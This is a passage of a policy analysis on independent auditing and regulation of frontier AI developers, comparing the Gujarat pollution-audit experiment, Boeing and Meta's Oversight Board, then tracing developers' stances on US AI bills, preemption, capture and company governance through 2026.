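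*Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a test of a different audit system, run with the state regulator on all 473 eligible plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose about half of the plants, most of them textile factories, for the new system, which ran through 2009 and 2010. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central pool. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a fifth of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

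Under the old system, audit reports were often false. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit that would have cost roughly 40,000 to do properly, which suggests that many auditors never took all the samples. Auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the legal limit for soot and dust from boiler chimneys, but the figure was 59 per cent in the repeat readings. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' figures fell just under the limit.

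The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent, from roughly 29 in every 100 readings to about 5. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more honestly at the plants with the new rules, so the improvement came from the incentives and not from better auditors.

Duflo and colleagues argue that several changes are needed at once because each would be weak alone. In an invented example, a false report keeps a client worth 10 to the auditor, and losing the licence would cost the auditor 40. If repeat readings catch one lie in five, lying costs 8 on average, so the auditor still gains by lying. A better fee might raise the value of the licence to 60, which would raise the average cost of lying to 12 and remove that gain. Random assignment helps even more, because the plant cannot reward a lenient auditor with next year's contract. The plant could still offer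 a bribe, so the repeat readings remain necessary.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution at the plants under the new rules was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. For organic waste in water, a drop of that size would be about 43 milligrams per litre. Plants discharged 191 on average, and the limit was 30. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. The regulator seldom punished small violations severely, but it threatened closure or cut off the electricity in more than 70 per cent of cases where a plant exceeded the limit tenfold. Honest audits made those plants expect punishment, while plants just over the limit had much less to fear. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed.

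The result on honest reporting is much stronger than the pollution result, which relies partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. Limiting the influence of the highest readings reduces the pollution estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. The researchers found some evidence that the accuracy bonus helped, but otherwise could not separate the effects of the four changes. Collusion between auditors and the people checking them may also take more than two years to develop.

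The factories did not volunteer. The regulator informed them by letter, and the industry had recently sued, without success, to end the audits. Duflo and colleagues say that in every audit market they know of, the audited party hires the auditor directly.

American AI bills also mostly let developers choose their own auditors. AI Frontiers gives two recent examples. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verification organisations, and a Connecticut pilot lets officials approve up to five such organisations. Illinois also lets the developer choose its auditor. Even if the auditor's fee cannot depend on its findings, it has an incentive to please the developer so that it is hired again the next year.

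### Boeing: company employees acting for the regulator

American law has long let the Federal Aviation Administration delegate safety work to engineers in the industry, because aircraft are complex and the agency cannot employ enough specialists. In 2011 the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill cited aviation's designated engineers as an example of an industry policing itself alongside a government regulator. By then the agency had broadened Boeing's role, letting the company select and manage employees who approved parts of its designs on the agency's behalf.

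Boeing's 737 MAX had new software that could push the nose down in response to a single sensor. During testing, Boeing made the software much more powerful than its original safety assessment had assumed, and key engineers at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) later told investigators they had not known about the change. Boeing also persuaded the FAA to leave the software out of the pilots' manual. The sensor gave false readings on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

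Boeing gave up very little control under delegation, which explains why it was happy with the arrangement. It was competing with a new Airbus model, and certification by its own staff was faster. Those staff answered to managers with deadlines. In a 2016 Boeing survey, about four in ten respondents said they had felt undue pressure.

Regulators around the world grounded the Boeing 737 MAX, for 20 months in the United States. In December 2020 Congress required the Federal Aviation Administration to approve the individuals who act on its behalf and made it illegal for companies to interfere with them. Boeing's conduct changed mostly because it could not sell or deliver its main product, a consequence that no engineer acting for the agency had been able to threaten.

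Flying became very safe during decades when industry engineers did much of the certification, so one aircraft's failure does not prove that delegation always fails. The agency's mistake was to let the company decide which changes were important enough to report. As a result, it did not know which parts of the design it should have examined itself.

### Meta: a court for individual posts

Facebook, now Meta, set up its Oversight Board without being legally required to. In late 2018, after two years of criticism over election interference and privacy, Mark Zuckerberg said the company should not make so many important decisions about speech on its own. He stood to gain from handing some of these decisions to others, since almost any decision about a politician's post angered many users.

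Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for its Oversight Board in 2019 and added $150 million in 2022, so that it could not punish the board by cutting its budget. The trust pays the members, who include judges, journalists and a former prime minister of Denmark. Meta chose the first co-chairs and helped them choose the other members. The board started taking cases in October 2020.

Meta must obey its Oversight Board's ruling on whether a particular post stays up, unless that would break the law. The board can also recommend policy changes, which Meta must answer publicly but may reject. In 2023 the board told Meta to remove a video in which Hun Sen, then prime minister of Cambodia, threatened his opponents, and recommended suspending his accounts for six months. Meta removed the video but declined to suspend him.

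The suspension of Donald Trump showed another limit on the power of Meta's Oversight Board. In May 2021 the board upheld the suspension but said Meta had no basis for making it indefinite, and Meta set a term of two years. While considering the case, the board had asked how Facebook's design had affected the reach of Trump's posts, and Meta refused to answer. The board had no power over the ranking system, which determines what billions of people see and much of the company's revenue.

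The board changed Meta's conduct within its remit. Meta restored posts it would otherwise have left down and adopted many recommendations, such as telling users more precisely which rule they had broken. But in January 2025 Meta ended its American fact-checking programme and loosened its rules on hateful speech without first consulting the board. The trust had protected the board's income but could not widen its jurisdiction, which Meta had written into the charter.

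Andrew Hall proposes a board for Anthropic that could delay a release, which would give it much more power than Meta's board has. Meta's example suggests that a company will fund an independent body generously if that body has no power over the main product. It is weak evidence about whether a company would accept Hall's version, since Meta never offered anything like it.

### What carries over to AI

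The small number of frontier developers is an advantage. In 2011, 26 utilities ran every American nuclear plant, few enough that their chief executives could meet in one room and explain a bad grade. Only six companies signed the White House accord. Frontier developers also share a reputation to some extent, because a catastrophe involving one company's model would probably lead to rules for all of them.

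But the utilities competed much less than AI developers do, so they could lend one another inspectors and share details of equipment failures without giving up much. An inspector on loan from Google would learn things about an unreleased OpenAI model that Google could use. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill found the same problem in offshore drilling, where companies guarded their methods and feared that joint safety efforts would expose them to antitrust claims. The commission also said that the American Petroleum Institute should not police the industry, because the institute lobbied against safety rules. By the same reasoning, a trade group such as TechNet, which opposed the Illinois audit clause, should not inspect AI developers.

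Gujarat's central pool looks easier to copy. There are only a handful of AI developers and not many more qualified evaluators, so random assignment would matter less than it did among dozens of audit firms. But a public body could still choose each evaluator and pay it from a levy on developers. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, as an AI evaluator surely would. The most important feature in Gujarat was that plants could not dismiss their auditors, and the same rule could apply to AI developers.

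The speed of change in AI is a harder problem. A nuclear inspector can return after two years and find much the same reactor, but a yearly audit of an AI developer may describe a model the developer no longer sells. With the 737 MAX, the dangerous change came after the original assessment. Outsiders need to hear about changes as the company makes them, and embedded evaluators might be able to if their contracts entitle them to.

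AI also lacks an agreed measure of safety. In Gujarat, the auditor and the engineer who checked the auditor's work sampled the same outlet with the same equipment, and the law set a limit in milligrams, so a large gap between their readings was good evidence of a false report. Two competent evaluators might honestly disagree about whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Repeating their tests would reveal the disagreement but not who was wrong, so there would be no basis for awarding a bonus for accuracy.

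Nuclear safety has no single measure either, but unplanned shutdowns and radiation doses occur often enough to reveal that a plant is deteriorating before there is a disaster. The nearest equivalent for AI may be the incident reports that states have begun to require. King and Lenox could test Responsible Care only because a federal law had made factories report their emissions, and they thought such a study would be almost impossible in many other industries. If AI developers have to report incidents consistently, researchers could eventually compare the companies that made a pledge with those that did not. The same doubt would apply to the figures, though, because the developer that looked hardest for incidents could appear the most dangerous.

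## What developers said about binding laws, 2023 to 2026

Developers' positions on binding laws, given in letters, testimony and company posts, changed a good deal between 2023 and 2026. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked senators for a licensing agency in 2023, then agreed in 2025 that compulsory government approval would be "disastrous". By September 2026 his company supported compulsory audits. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted safety tests before release in 2023, supported disclosure laws in 2025, and in June 2026 called for a regulator that could block a model.

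### Early requests and SB 1047

In May 2023 Altman told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable models and take the licence away from any company that broke its safety standards. He also called for independent audits. Two months later Amodei told the same subcommittee that new models should have to pass tests before release, as cars and aeroplanes do, and that outsiders should run some of those tests. Neither man risked much by asking, because Congress was not close to passing any such law.

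In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, which contained some of what AI developers had asked for. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. It would have required developers of these models to write and follow a safety protocol, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire an independent auditor every year. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe.

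OpenAI opposed the bill. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote in an August 2024 letter that the federal government should regulate frontier AI and that the bill might drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. The bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, replied that Kwon had not criticised a single provision. Since Congress had no such law ready, OpenAI was in practice asking for no binding rules in the near future. Google and Meta also opposed the bill. Meta worried most about its effect on models the company releases for anyone to download and alter.

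Anthropic asked legislators to amend the bill so that the state would penalise companies after a catastrophe instead of policing their safety practices beforehand, and to drop a planned new state agency. Legislators made many of these changes, and Amodei then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain. Elon Musk, the owner of xAI, said California should probably pass it. Newsom vetoed the bill that September, objecting that it singled out the largest models regardless of how companies used them.

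Two years later, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote that he had "mixed feelings" about SB 1047 because of the danger of writing detailed requirements too early. (He calls the bill a law, but it was never enacted.) He said Anthropic had met this problem in its own voluntary policy, where requirements that matter little can take up 95 per cent of the compliance effort while the policy misses some of the biggest risks. A company can rewrite its own policy when that happens, but not a statute. This is a fair point, but it fits awkwardly with his 2023 testimony, in which he called for compulsory tests even though the risks were vaguer then.

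### Disclosure laws and the European code

After the veto, Wiener wrote a lighter bill, SB 53, which became California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and follow it, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. An earlier draft also required outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before the final vote.

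Anthropic endorsed SB 53 about three weeks before Newsom signed it. The company said it would have preferred a federal law but expected the technology to advance before one passed. OpenAI did not endorse the bill. Its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, had asked Newsom in August 2025 to treat a company as compliant if it had already signed the European code or a testing agreement with the federal government. After Newsom signed the bill, OpenAI and Meta spoke well of it. The law has been in force since January 2026.

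New York's legislature passed a much stronger bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the company had taken no position but worried that the bill was too broad and might hurt smaller companies. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after legislators agreed to bring it close to California's law and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. Anthropic and OpenAI welcomed the result, which takes effect in January 2027. Amodei now counts RAISE among the laws Anthropic helped to pass, which is fair for the final version but not for the bill first approved.

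In July 2025 the European Union published a code of practice for general-purpose models, which gives developers one way to comply with the AI Act, a binding law it had already passed. For the most capable models, signatories commit to a written safety framework, reports to the European Commission's AI Office and, in most cases, evaluation by outsiders. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the code, though Google warned that the Act and the code could slow AI development in Europe. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

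The signatures are weak evidence of how much these companies like regulation, because the Act applied to them anyway and signing was the easiest way to comply. Meta's refusal is better evidence, because Meta refused even though the Commission had indicated that companies outside the code might face more requests for information. The Commission's powers to enforce these duties were due to begin in August 2026. They include fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover and the formal authority to order a model off the market.

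### Outside auditors in state law

Illinois went beyond disclosure with SB 315, which requires yearly audits from 2028. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it. Amodei's essay lists SB 315 with the California and New York laws as transparency legislation, although the audit requirement is its main difference from them.

Other states have started by regulating the auditors. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes two California laws that work together. SB 813 requires a state agency to convene working groups, which will set standards and procedures for private assessors called independent verification organisations (IVOs). AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from selling or carrying out audits. Virginia's HB 797 calls for a legislative commission to recommend how the state should license IVOs, so a licensing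 bill could follow in 2027. A bill pending in the New York State Senate would add outside verification to the RAISE Act, but the verifier would check only whether a large developer had followed its own framework.

Fathom, a nonprofit that developed much of the private-verifier model, supports it, and the model has also appealed to people who want to limit developers' liability. The first version of SB 813 would have given certified developers a defence against some injury claims. The law California enacted mostly covers the verifiers' qualifications and procedures.

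### Amodei asks for a regulator that can block releases

On 10 June 2026 Anthropic published a legislative proposal, and Amodei published his essay to explain it. Until then, he wrote, Anthropic had favoured disclosure because nobody knew what form the dangers would take. Rules requiring companies to publish their tests and report incidents would produce evidence that legislators could later use to write narrower and better laws. He thought the time for those laws had come. His main evidence was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose cybersecurity abilities, he argued, could threaten banks and critical infrastructure. He expected biological risks to follow soon.

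Amodei wanted compulsory testing in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated AI research that could speed up the other dangers. The tester could be a government agency similar to the Federal Aviation Administration, or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. If the results showed an unacceptable risk, the government could block or reverse the model's release. Developers would also have to protect their models from theft and report incidents promptly. He added that much stricter rules might become necessary if AI came to resemble weapons-grade nuclear material.

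He asked for two main limits on the power to block. It should cover only the four areas, and the law should protect against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. He did not explain in the essay how the law would do this. The importance of that missing detail became clear two days later, when the Commerce Department sent Anthropic the unexplained order that led it to switch off its two most advanced models.

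The aviation comparison also raises a problem, because private testers could repeat the FAA's mistake with Boeing's 737 MAX unless they can see changes to a model for themselves.

According to Quartz (2026), the rules in Anthropic's framework would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the figure in state law, if the developer earned more than $500 million from AI or spent more than $1 billion on AI research. Anthropic (2026) said it was more confident about some parts of the framework than others and encouraged states to adapt it to their own capacity.

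OpenAI had published its own proposal, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, eight days earlier. It calls for basing a national law on the state ones, strengthening the Commerce Department's testing centre and preparing the government more broadly for AI's dangers. Khan finds that Anthropic's plan would let a regulator block a release, but OpenAI's would not give its evaluator that power.

### What the FRONTIER Act would require

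In Congress, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act in June. It would have required large developers to hire federally licensed IVOs to assess them twice a year, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). IAPP's *A view from DC* noted that the draft relied entirely on private audits after training and gave no federal agency a veto. In July the sponsors introduced a revised bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, which sorts developers into tiers and does include a power to stop a model.

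| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | A frontier developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Also publish and follow a safety framework, register, and hire an outside auditor every year |
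| Very large | A frontier developer with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Also hire a licensed IVO, which reports at least every six months |

The money is counted over the previous three years, so a developer with revenue of about $1.7 billion a year would reach the top tier if its spending was also that high. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic would almost certainly be in it. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise the thresholds but not lower them. If developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing power, some of those models could fall outside the law, and the Under Secretary could not bring them under it without Congress.

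The yearly audit resembles Illinois's, including the rules on choosing and paying the auditor, who checks whether the company followed its own framework. However, the Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for frameworks, so a company could not make the audit easy by promising very little.

An IVO would have the harder task of judging whether the framework and the company's practices are good enough. The bill treats risk reduction as adequate when a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model with $200 billion of expected benefits and a 1 per cent chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster would pass, because the expected loss is $100 billion. A model with the same risk and only $50 billion of benefits would fail. The bill could therefore allow the most valuable models to be the most dangerous, and it does not specify whose estimate of the benefits to use. Most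 people would probably expect a safety law to set some ceiling on risk.

If the IVO finds a weakness, the developer has 14 days to say how it will respond, and the IVO has seven more to judge whether that is enough. Missing these steps can cost $1 million a day. The bill doesn't directly require the developer to make the recommended fix, but the Under Secretary may write rules that require it in some circumstances. An IVO can lose its licence if models it approved prove inadequately protected. People harmed by such a model could sue the IVO only for death or serious injury from wilful misconduct, and they would need clear and convincing evidence.

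The Secretary of Commerce may suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary must make a new finding each time to renew it. The Secretary must give written reasons and, if the developer asks, justify the order at a hearing. Breaking an order can cost $10 million a day, and anyone who does so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

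These provisions look like an answer to Amodei's request for safeguards and to the events of June. They would be the only lawful way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. But the bill would still allow a repeat of June, when Anthropic's models were unavailable for 18 days, because the Secretary has 30 days to decide after a developer requests a hearing, and no court can review a provisional order except on constitutional claims. An official could also cite a different ground, such as espionage, and argue that the safeguards did not apply.

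The emergency power is narrower than Amodei's proposal. He wanted models tested before release and blocked if their risks were unacceptable, whereas the Secretary could use the power only after finding that a catastrophic risk was present or impending.

### Reactions to the bill

Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, called the FRONTIER Act the most promising proposal so far for governing frontier risks. He liked that it leaves technical standards to the licensed verifiers, who can update them more easily than Congress can. Fathom (2026) welcomed the bill but wanted the government to be able to make companies close known gaps before a catastrophe is imminent. Some companies had thought even the June draft too demanding. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported industry objections to the draft's audit and data-sharing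 requirements.

On 15 September Lehane told a roundtable of lawmakers that OpenAI supported the bill's requirement for independent audits, though it did not endorse the rest. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* described this as the company's first support for a federal mandate of that kind. But Altman had asked senators for independent audits in 2023, and Tech Jack Solutions, a compliance vendor, summarised the June blueprint as recommending them every year. In September OpenAI went further by supporting a clause in an actual bill.

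Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat who helps lead his party's work on AI in the House, thought audits were not enough. He wanted mandatory government review of the most advanced models, according to *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents* from Amuse on X, a partisan newsletter drawing on reports in the Washington Examiner.

The day after Lehane spoke, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other groups, including Consumer Reports and Common Cause, wrote to the Senate's leaders. They wanted binding government safety standards because they did not trust companies to write the rules for their own products. They also wanted compulsory independent audits and no federal override of stronger state laws. Two weeks later, six companies signed the White House accord, in which they promised to use outside auditors but accepted none of these legal duties.

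The campaign groups and OpenAI both wanted compulsory audits, so they disagreed mainly about what the auditor would measure and who would act on the result. Under OpenAI's June plan, an evaluator who found a serious danger could not have stopped the release. The government reviewer Gottheimer wanted presumably could have stopped it, but would have needed staff able to judge the newest models, and such people are scarce. His approach would also have given more influence to whichever administration was in office.

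### Preemption as the price of support

Nearly all of these positions address federal preemption, in which a national law overrides state laws on the same matter. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for relief from state AI laws in return for voluntary cooperation with federal testers. The House then passed a ten-year freeze on such laws. Amodei called the freeze too blunt in a newspaper article, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

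The administration kept opposing state AI laws without Congress. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge them in court. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the White House told Utah's senate in February 2026 that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, a Republican's disclosure bill, and the bill then died there. xAI sued Colorado over a broader AI law. The state replaced that law with a weaker one in May, before any court had ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

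The June House draft would have frozen state laws for three years. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considered it the best federal plan for frontier safety yet, but worse than no law because of the freeze. The same month, 203 state legislators from 42 states wrote to oppose it. Rozen (2026), in *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws*, reported that Anthropic wanted Congress to leave state rules alone unless it passed a "rigorous" law on catastrophic risks. Anthropic's own proposal would have displaced much state law, so the company was willing to accept preemption in return for a federal law it considered strong enough.

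OpenAI called its approach "reverse federalism". In July, Lehane (2026) praised California, New York and Illinois in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* for moving the country towards a common baseline, but he treated their laws as drafts for a national one. Once Congress acted, the states might no longer be able to go further.

The FRONTIER Act would forbid states to impose "new substantive obligations" on developers for disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. The ban has no end date. States could still pass general laws, protect children, regulate the businesses and people who use AI, and set rules for their own purchases. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the ban's targets. However, a court might decide that duties already in force when Congress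 acted were not "new".

Supporters of a single national rule argue that companies can't follow dozens of different ones. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. It also estimated that preempting state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, though Broadband Breakfast notes that this estimate rests on the group's own assumptions. CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, said that inconsistent rules weigh most heavily on smaller businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). This argument is plausible for AI rules in general but much less convincing for frontier safety, where only three states have laws, those laws share a threshold and much of their content, and small businesses are exempt.

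On 19 November Trahan announced that she would change the clause into a floor, so that state laws stronger than the federal one would survive. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Obernolte has not agreed and that she may go ahead without him. She also plans to require disclosure and audits when companies use AI to build better AI. The FRONTIER Act has been in committee since it was introduced on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), and it will lapse when the new Congress meets in January. Democrats will then control both chambers, so a floor has a much better chance than in the summer, but Trump could veto it.

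### The charge of regulatory capture

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to capture its regulators and blamed it for a rush of state laws that he said was damaging start-ups. Amodei replied that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers and that the company had supported SB 53 partly because it exempted small firms.

Amodei's side of this argument is stronger. In the economists' account of raising rivals' costs, a dominant company wants rules that fall hardest on smaller competitors, but the laws developers endorsed fall hardest on the largest companies. Only a very large developer would need an IVO under the FRONTIER Act. Rep. Obernolte's office quotes one of the sponsors, Scott Franklin, saying that the bill covers only the handful of companies with the most powerful models. Anthropic also proposed a regulator that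 could block Anthropic's products, an odd request if the company wanted only protection from competition.

Amuse on X makes a better version of the charge. If only a few organisations qualify as verifiers, developers will have to wait for them, and a company with plenty of cash can survive the delay more easily than a newcomer. A newcomer would face this problem only after reaching the top tier, by which time it would have spent at least $10 billion. The bill also requires a yearly study of whether the market has enough verifiers. The argument is a reason to watch the supply of verifiers, but it does not show that incumbents wrote the rules to exclude anyone.

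The charge that developers have kept the rules weak is harder to dismiss. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compared state bills and foreign rules up to June 2026 and found that the strictest state bills failed, while modest ones that mirrored what companies already did became law. SB 1047 failed, SB 53 lost its audit requirement, and RAISE lost its ban on unreasonably risky releases. In each case, developers praised the weaker version. Federal preemption could then make that weaker standard the most that any state may require.

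Causes other than capture could also have produced this result. Legislators short of expertise have good reason to copy practices that companies have already tried, and Newsom gave his own reasons for his veto. The campaign against the strict bills also included companies and trade groups that opposed the lighter ones. Illinois passed its audit requirement over TechNet's objections, and Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law, SB 5, after CCIA had asked him to veto it. An industry that had captured its regulators would presumably have stopped both. The record best fits Sam Peltzman's version of the theory, in which officials give each organised group part of what it wants.

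Developers could also influence private verifiers, because each developer would choose and pay its IVO, which would want to keep the work. Fathom answers that licensing and the threat of losing the licence will keep verifiers honest. This is reasonable, but the FRONTIER Act keeps the kind of dependence that the Gujarat experiment removed.

### What statements cannot show about motives

Anthropic and OpenAI both supported disclosure before they supported compulsory audits in an actual bill. Both wanted one national standard that spared small firms, and both were open to private verifiers. A company would take these positions if it wanted to avoid stricter rules, if its managers feared a race and wanted rivals under the same rules, or if it thought regulators should learn before they acted. The letters alone are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

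The reasons companies give can change while their interests stay the same. Amodei attributed Anthropic's preference for disclosure to the state of the evidence in 2023 and 2024, but he had asked for mandatory tests in 2023. He may have changed his mind twice, or he may have supported whatever he thought could pass. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 by arguing that regulation should be federal. It later supported a federal audit requirement, which counts somewhat in its favour, but by then it also faced three state laws.

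A company's position is especially hard to judge when it supports only part of a bill. Lehane's endorsement of the audit clause does not show whether OpenAI would fight the emergency powers, accept them quietly or trade them for preemption. A company can also praise a bill while a trade group that represents it asks for a veto. The public does not hear the private requests that legislators receive.

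When Amodei asked for a government power to block releases, no bill in Congress contained one, so he risked little by asking. Two days later, a government order cost Anthropic 18 days of sales from its best models, and the company still said the government should be able to block unsafe releases. Keeping that position despite the lost sales makes it more believable, although the version of the power Anthropic was defending would have treated it better than the order did.

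Trahan's floor may test companies' support for binding law more clearly than anything they have written so far. In the worked example, a strict law cost a developer 100, and backing a lighter one cost 30 because it ruled out the strict one. Under a floor, a state could still pass the strict law. If the chance of that were one in two, backing the federal bill would cost 30 + 50 = 80, against 50 for resisting and 35 for offering assurances. A company that cared only about cost would withdraw its support unless it expected the federal law to cut the chance of a strict state law to below one in twenty. A company that kept its support would probably care about something besides cost, unless it was counting on Trump to veto the bill.

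## Owners, investors and political spending

Owners choose the directors who hire and fire a company's managers, and a few owners spend millions of their own dollars on elections. Prospectuses, lobbying reports and campaign finance records cover much of this ownership and spending. Both are harder to fake than a letter to a legislator, and a company that lies in these records can face penalties.

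### Who can agree to oversight

Meta and xAI have the simplest arrangements, with one man controlling each. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta through shares that carry ten votes each. Elon Musk controls xAI through SpaceX, whose stock-market listing in June 2026 concentrated power in his hands, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Either man could sign a contract with outside inspectors even if most other shareholders objected, and they could not make him sign one. For years, Meta resisted investors who raised children's safety at its annual meetings, then agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion over the issue.

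Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, whose founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have long held about half the votes. DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis said in September that the direction of Amodei's plan to slow AI development was correct, as The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* reports. But DeepMind cannot bind Alphabet, which would have to weigh an inspector's demands against the rest of its business.

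The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, appoints every director of OpenAI's business, so it could formally replace a board that refused outside inspectors. A Foundation committee can also veto safety-related decisions. Since October 2025 the business has been a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance investors' profits against a stated public purpose. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, reports Harvard law professor Jesse Fried's criticism that nearly every Foundation director also sits on the company's board. Because of this overlap, Foundation directors who replaced the company's board would mostly be removing themselves.

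Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* and thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* describe the five classes of stock in the prospectus for Anthropic's November 2026 listing.

| Class | Main holders | Power |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors | 49.9 per cent of the votes on general matters |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters, from a single share |
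| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Votes on a few special matters, mostly in proportion to shares they have pledged to charity |
| N | Partners such as Google and Amazon | Almost no votes |

Each founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Any four of the seven can therefore decide a general shareholder question even if every other investor opposes them. If pension funds proposed ending the evaluators' access because it slowed releases, four founders could defeat the proposal. They could also defeat a proposal for stricter inspection.

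The Trust is meant to have five members with no financial interest in the company. It can change the board but cannot dismiss the chief executive directly. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* complained in 2024 that stockholders could apparently overrule the Trust and that Anthropic had not published the details. Fried and his co-author Idan Reiter wrote in 2026 that a supermajority of investors could end the Trust. The prospectus appeared later, and thezvi reads it as letting the founders overrule the Trust if the employees vote with them.

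Fried likes this kill switch because trustees who know they can lose their positions will not push the company too far. This is good for investors but much less reassuring for everyone else, since the trustees would be most likely to back down in a serious dispute over safety. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 Harvard Law Review article discussed below, points out that the company and large stockholders can sue the trustees but are unlikely to do so for allowing something unsafe and profitable.

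### What Anthropic told investors

CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the filing warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies going public list nearly every risk they can think of, partly because a warning helps protect them if investors later sue, so the length of Anthropic's list is poor evidence of candour.

Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, quotes Anthropic telling investors that it had advocated rules that could "slow our growth relative to competitors" and would probably continue to do so. Anthropic also told them that its public purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities at shareholders' expense. If it planned to drop these positions after going public, it would have had some reason to omit these statements, although they also offer protection against lawsuits.

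Anthropic also told investors that regulators had used its disclosures as a basis for closer scrutiny or stricter requirements than less transparent competitors faced. In the worked example of a developer choosing its response, assurances made a strict law less likely. If Anthropic's experience is typical, volunteering evidence may instead attract regulation and teach rivals to publish less. That would give a transparent company a selfish reason to want a disclosure law that covers every developer.

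Thezvi concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will slow down only if the whole industry does. Anthropic plans to use AI to build better AI, and it told investors that it expects to fall behind its rivals if the plan fails. A charter that protects managers from shareholders can't protect them from this kind of competition.

Anthropic also has about $450 billion in cloud computing agreements over seven to ten years, most of which it cannot cancel, according to a Wall Street Journal count that thezvi quotes. Spread evenly, the payments would be between $45 billion and $64 billion a year. Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, enough to make those payments for two or three years without any revenue. Thezvi puts all its computing commitments nearer $800 billion, in which case the money would last between one and two years. A 90-day delay to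 one release, which Andrew Hall's proposed board could impose, would threaten the growth that investors paid for but not Anthropic's survival.

### OpenAI's decision to wait

In September 2026 OpenAI said it would not go public that year while it continued its safety efforts, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Altman called 2026 an "ill-advised moment" for a listing and ruled one out before 2027. OpenAI had already filed confidential paperwork, so a 2026 listing had been a real possibility.

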